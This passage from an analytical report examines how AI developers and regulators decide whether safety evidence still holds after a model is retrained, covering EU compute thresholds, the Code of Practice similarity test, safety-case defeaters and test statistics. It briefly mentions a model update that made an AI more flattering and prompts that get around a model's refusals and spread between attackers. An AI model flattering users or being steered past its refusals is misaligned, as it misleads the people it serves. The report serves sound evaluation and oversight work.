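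Training computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. It is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of text fragments the model trains on. If the original model trained on 15 trillion fragments, fine-tuning all its weights reaches the threshold at about 5 trillion. A set of 10,000 examples with 500 fragments each contains 5 million, a millionth of that amount. Yet fine-tuning on a narrow task can make some models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

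A lot of computation can also barely change the average, as happened when Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice.

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. But it uses the one-third threshold to decide which company has the duties of a provider, and a number that companies can easily calculate is useful for that. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold will spare most companies that fine-tune models from those duties.

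An original provider can retrain its model as much as it likes without creating a new one in law, but it must still assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, so it cannot assume that its earlier evidence still applies. The rule for other companies comes closer to treating changes as local. According to Orrick, a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. This division of legal responsibility is workable, but the modification may alter behaviour that only the original provider has tested.

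Leading developers have also used the size of a change in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluator METR, describes developers' commitments to test whether their models are approaching capabilities that could enable severe harm. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to do this after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covered incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities rose unexpectedly and significantly.

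In August 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was not notably more capable than Claude Opus 4. Its policy therefore did not require another full assessment, though the company ran some of the tests voluntarily. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the version in force since February 2026 is built on safety roadmaps and risk reports (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

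Triggers of this kind make some sense for dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with training, but less sense for a model's tendencies. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to share the chemistry it has already learned, even if it teaches the model no new chemistry.

### Comparing the complete models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies on similarity instead. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

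To serve as a safe reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
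- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must then show three things about the new model:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
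- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. In return, it does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

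None of these conditions requires the new model to be derived from the reference model. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) has a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". The corresponding section in an earlier METR example framework of the same name was headed "Safely derived models". The new wording suits neural networks better, because shared weights are a poor guide to shared behaviour.

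The test has some of the same weaknesses as substantial equivalence for medical devices. A model on the market in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, much as some old devices can be predicates without a safety review. The Code at least excludes such a model if there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. It is less clear whether a model that was only partly assessed, because it was similar to an older one, could itself become a reference. If it could, small increases in risk might add up over a series of models.

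A more serious weakness is that the conditions require the developer to measure capabilities, but for tendencies it is enough to know of no relevant difference. An update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o could make a model more flattering and leave every capability score unchanged, and a developer that had not tested for flattery would not know. The similarity test is therefore much better at detecting an increase in a model's ability to help build a weapon than an increase in its tendency to manipulate.

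The Code also requires a developer to update its report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies and this undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. If the change is deliberate, the developer must complete a full assessment before releasing the new version, but it need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The developer can therefore reuse earlier evidence, but deciding which parts are still appropriate raises the original problem of working out what the training affected.

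### Attaching conditions to the evidence

A safety case can at least show which evidence needs another look. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, including one for changes over time. The templates record possible objections to each claim, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. If a delivery robot fails a braking test, that rebuts the claim that it stops in time. Retraining the robot's object detector only undercuts the claim, because the old tests no longer support it but the robot may still stop in time.

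Their method also lets an argument replace a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, if a separate claim justifies the switch. Carrying evidence over to a new model is a switch of this kind. If a developer uses the old detector's results to support a claim about the new one, the safety case needs to state explicitly that the two are equivalent in the relevant respect and give evidence for that equivalence.

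*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes turning each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula that a computer can check. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle with a camera and a neural network that detects obstacles. If the network detects an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle brakes, and something behind might hit it. The safety case treats these false alarms as harmless, on the assumption that whatever is behind keeps at least its own braking distance away.

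Suppose vehicles in a factory travel at 2 metres a second, brake at 2 metres per second squared and stay 1.5 metres apart. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 1 metre, so the assumption that a vehicle can stop within the gap holds. If another factory runs the same vehicles at 3 metres a second, the braking distance rises to 2.25 metres and the assumption fails. Each formula has tags such as "braking distance", so an engineer who changes the speed can find the evidence that depends on it and have the software recheck each formula.

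What happens next depends on the result:

1. If every piece of evidence is still valid, the engineer updates the stored values. The researchers add that it may be wise to repeat some tests anyway, because the argument could have gaps.
2. If some evidence has become invalid, the engineer tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data.
3. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to rewrite it. This could happen if the network used to detect whole objects and now labels every pixel, because it can then make different kinds of error.

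Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how much work it saves. The method suits a change in speed because a physical formula links speed to braking distance, but nobody has such a formula for the effect of retraining on the detector. If the database contains a miss rate of 5 per cent and the safety case requires less than 6, the requirement will still appear to be met after retraining, even though the 5 per cent was measured on the old network. The developer could prevent this by tagging every measurement with the exact set of weights that produced it, so that loading new weights marks the old measurements as out of date. This would reliably identify the tests to repeat, but it would not justify skipping any of them.

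### Testing every trained version

Work on machine learning in aviation also starts from tests of the particular trained model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops flight software, describe a development process in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). Developers first define requirements, prepare data and decide how they will train and select the model. After training, they evaluate a single model on test data not used in training. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion could invalidate the earlier results.

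The report is not binding guidance, but its process implies fairly clearly that a developer who retrains a model would have to repeat the evaluation and later verification, because both concern one trained model. The requirements and much of the data work may still be valid. Cima and colleagues also warn that evaluating several models on the same test data can invalidate the performance guarantee unless the developer controls this carefully. Regular retraining makes this a real danger, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests may fit the model to those tests.

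How many tests does a new version need? Suppose it fails on a proportion p of the inputs it meets in use. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs this probability to be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Equivalently, if a model passes n tests without failing, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

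| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time to mark them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 50,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last row amounts to 25 years of work for one person, and the developer would have to repeat it after every update. Each failure also increases the number of tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, to about 4,700 in total after one failure and about 6,300 after two.

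The 95 per cent is the method's reliability for one planned set of tests. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without failing. If a developer trains 20 such models, gives each its own 3,000 tests and will release one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

### What the sample covers

The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a particular type of medical emergency, and the updated model gives dangerous advice every time. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 74 per cent chance of containing no such emergency, so the model would probably pass.

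The result would still be correct for average use, because 1 in 10,000 is less than 1 in 1,000, but it wouldn't show how often the model fails in emergencies. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in emergencies, the developer needs about 3,000 emergency tests. Collecting that many by random sampling would take about 30 million requests. Developers therefore write or select emergency cases deliberately, and the result then applies only to emergencies like the ones they thought of.

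People who try to misuse a model cause a further difficulty because they don't choose their requests at random. If one attacker finds a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, others can copy it, and a failure that used to occur once in a million requests may become common even though the model hasn't changed.

The tests must also be independent. If a developer writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 ways, it has 3,000 tests. But if the model always passes or fails all 30 rewordings of a question together, the 3,000 tests provide no more information than 100. The developer can then rule out only a failure rate above about 3 per cent.

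### Running the old and new versions side by side

If the developer still has the old version, it can give the same inputs to both. This makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose the old version gets 90 per cent of 10,000 cases right and the new one 90.2 per cent, with 30 negative flips and 50 corrections. If the developer had tested the versions on separate samples of 10,000, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would be about 0.42 percentage points. The improvement of 0.2 points would be impossible to distinguish from luck. With the same cases for both, the standard error is approximately

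√(30 + 50) / 10,000

or 0.09 points. To be as precise with separate samples, the developer would need about 22 times as many cases.

A paired test also provides a legitimate way to use the old version's evidence. Whenever the new version fails, either the old version failed on the same input or the case is a negative flip, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + negative flip rate

Suppose testing has shown that the old version fails on less than one in a million inputs. The developer runs both versions on 3,000 inputs and finds no negative flips, so the flip rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Adding the two limits puts the new version's failure rate below about 1.001 in 1,000. The old evidence adds almost nothing, because testing the new version alone on 3,000 inputs without a failure would have given about the same limit.

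To bring the limit down to about two in a million, the developer would have to run both versions on three million inputs. A computer could compare the two outputs for each input and pass only the disagreements to an expert, since the developer can rely on the old evidence where the versions agree. If they disagree on one input in 1,000, the expert has 3,000 cases to examine, which takes 50 hours instead of the 50,000 needed to examine all three million.

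This works only if the old evidence covers the same kind of inputs as the new comparison. Each of the two limits also has its own chance of error, so if each has 95 per cent confidence, the developer can claim only 90 per cent confidence in their sum.

This approach suits a classifier because a computer can easily tell whether two labels are the same. Two versions of a chatbot will rarely give the same answer word for word, so the developer would need another program to decide whether two answers are equally safe. If that program missed one dangerous difference in every 100,000 inputs, the developer could no longer claim a limit of two in a million.
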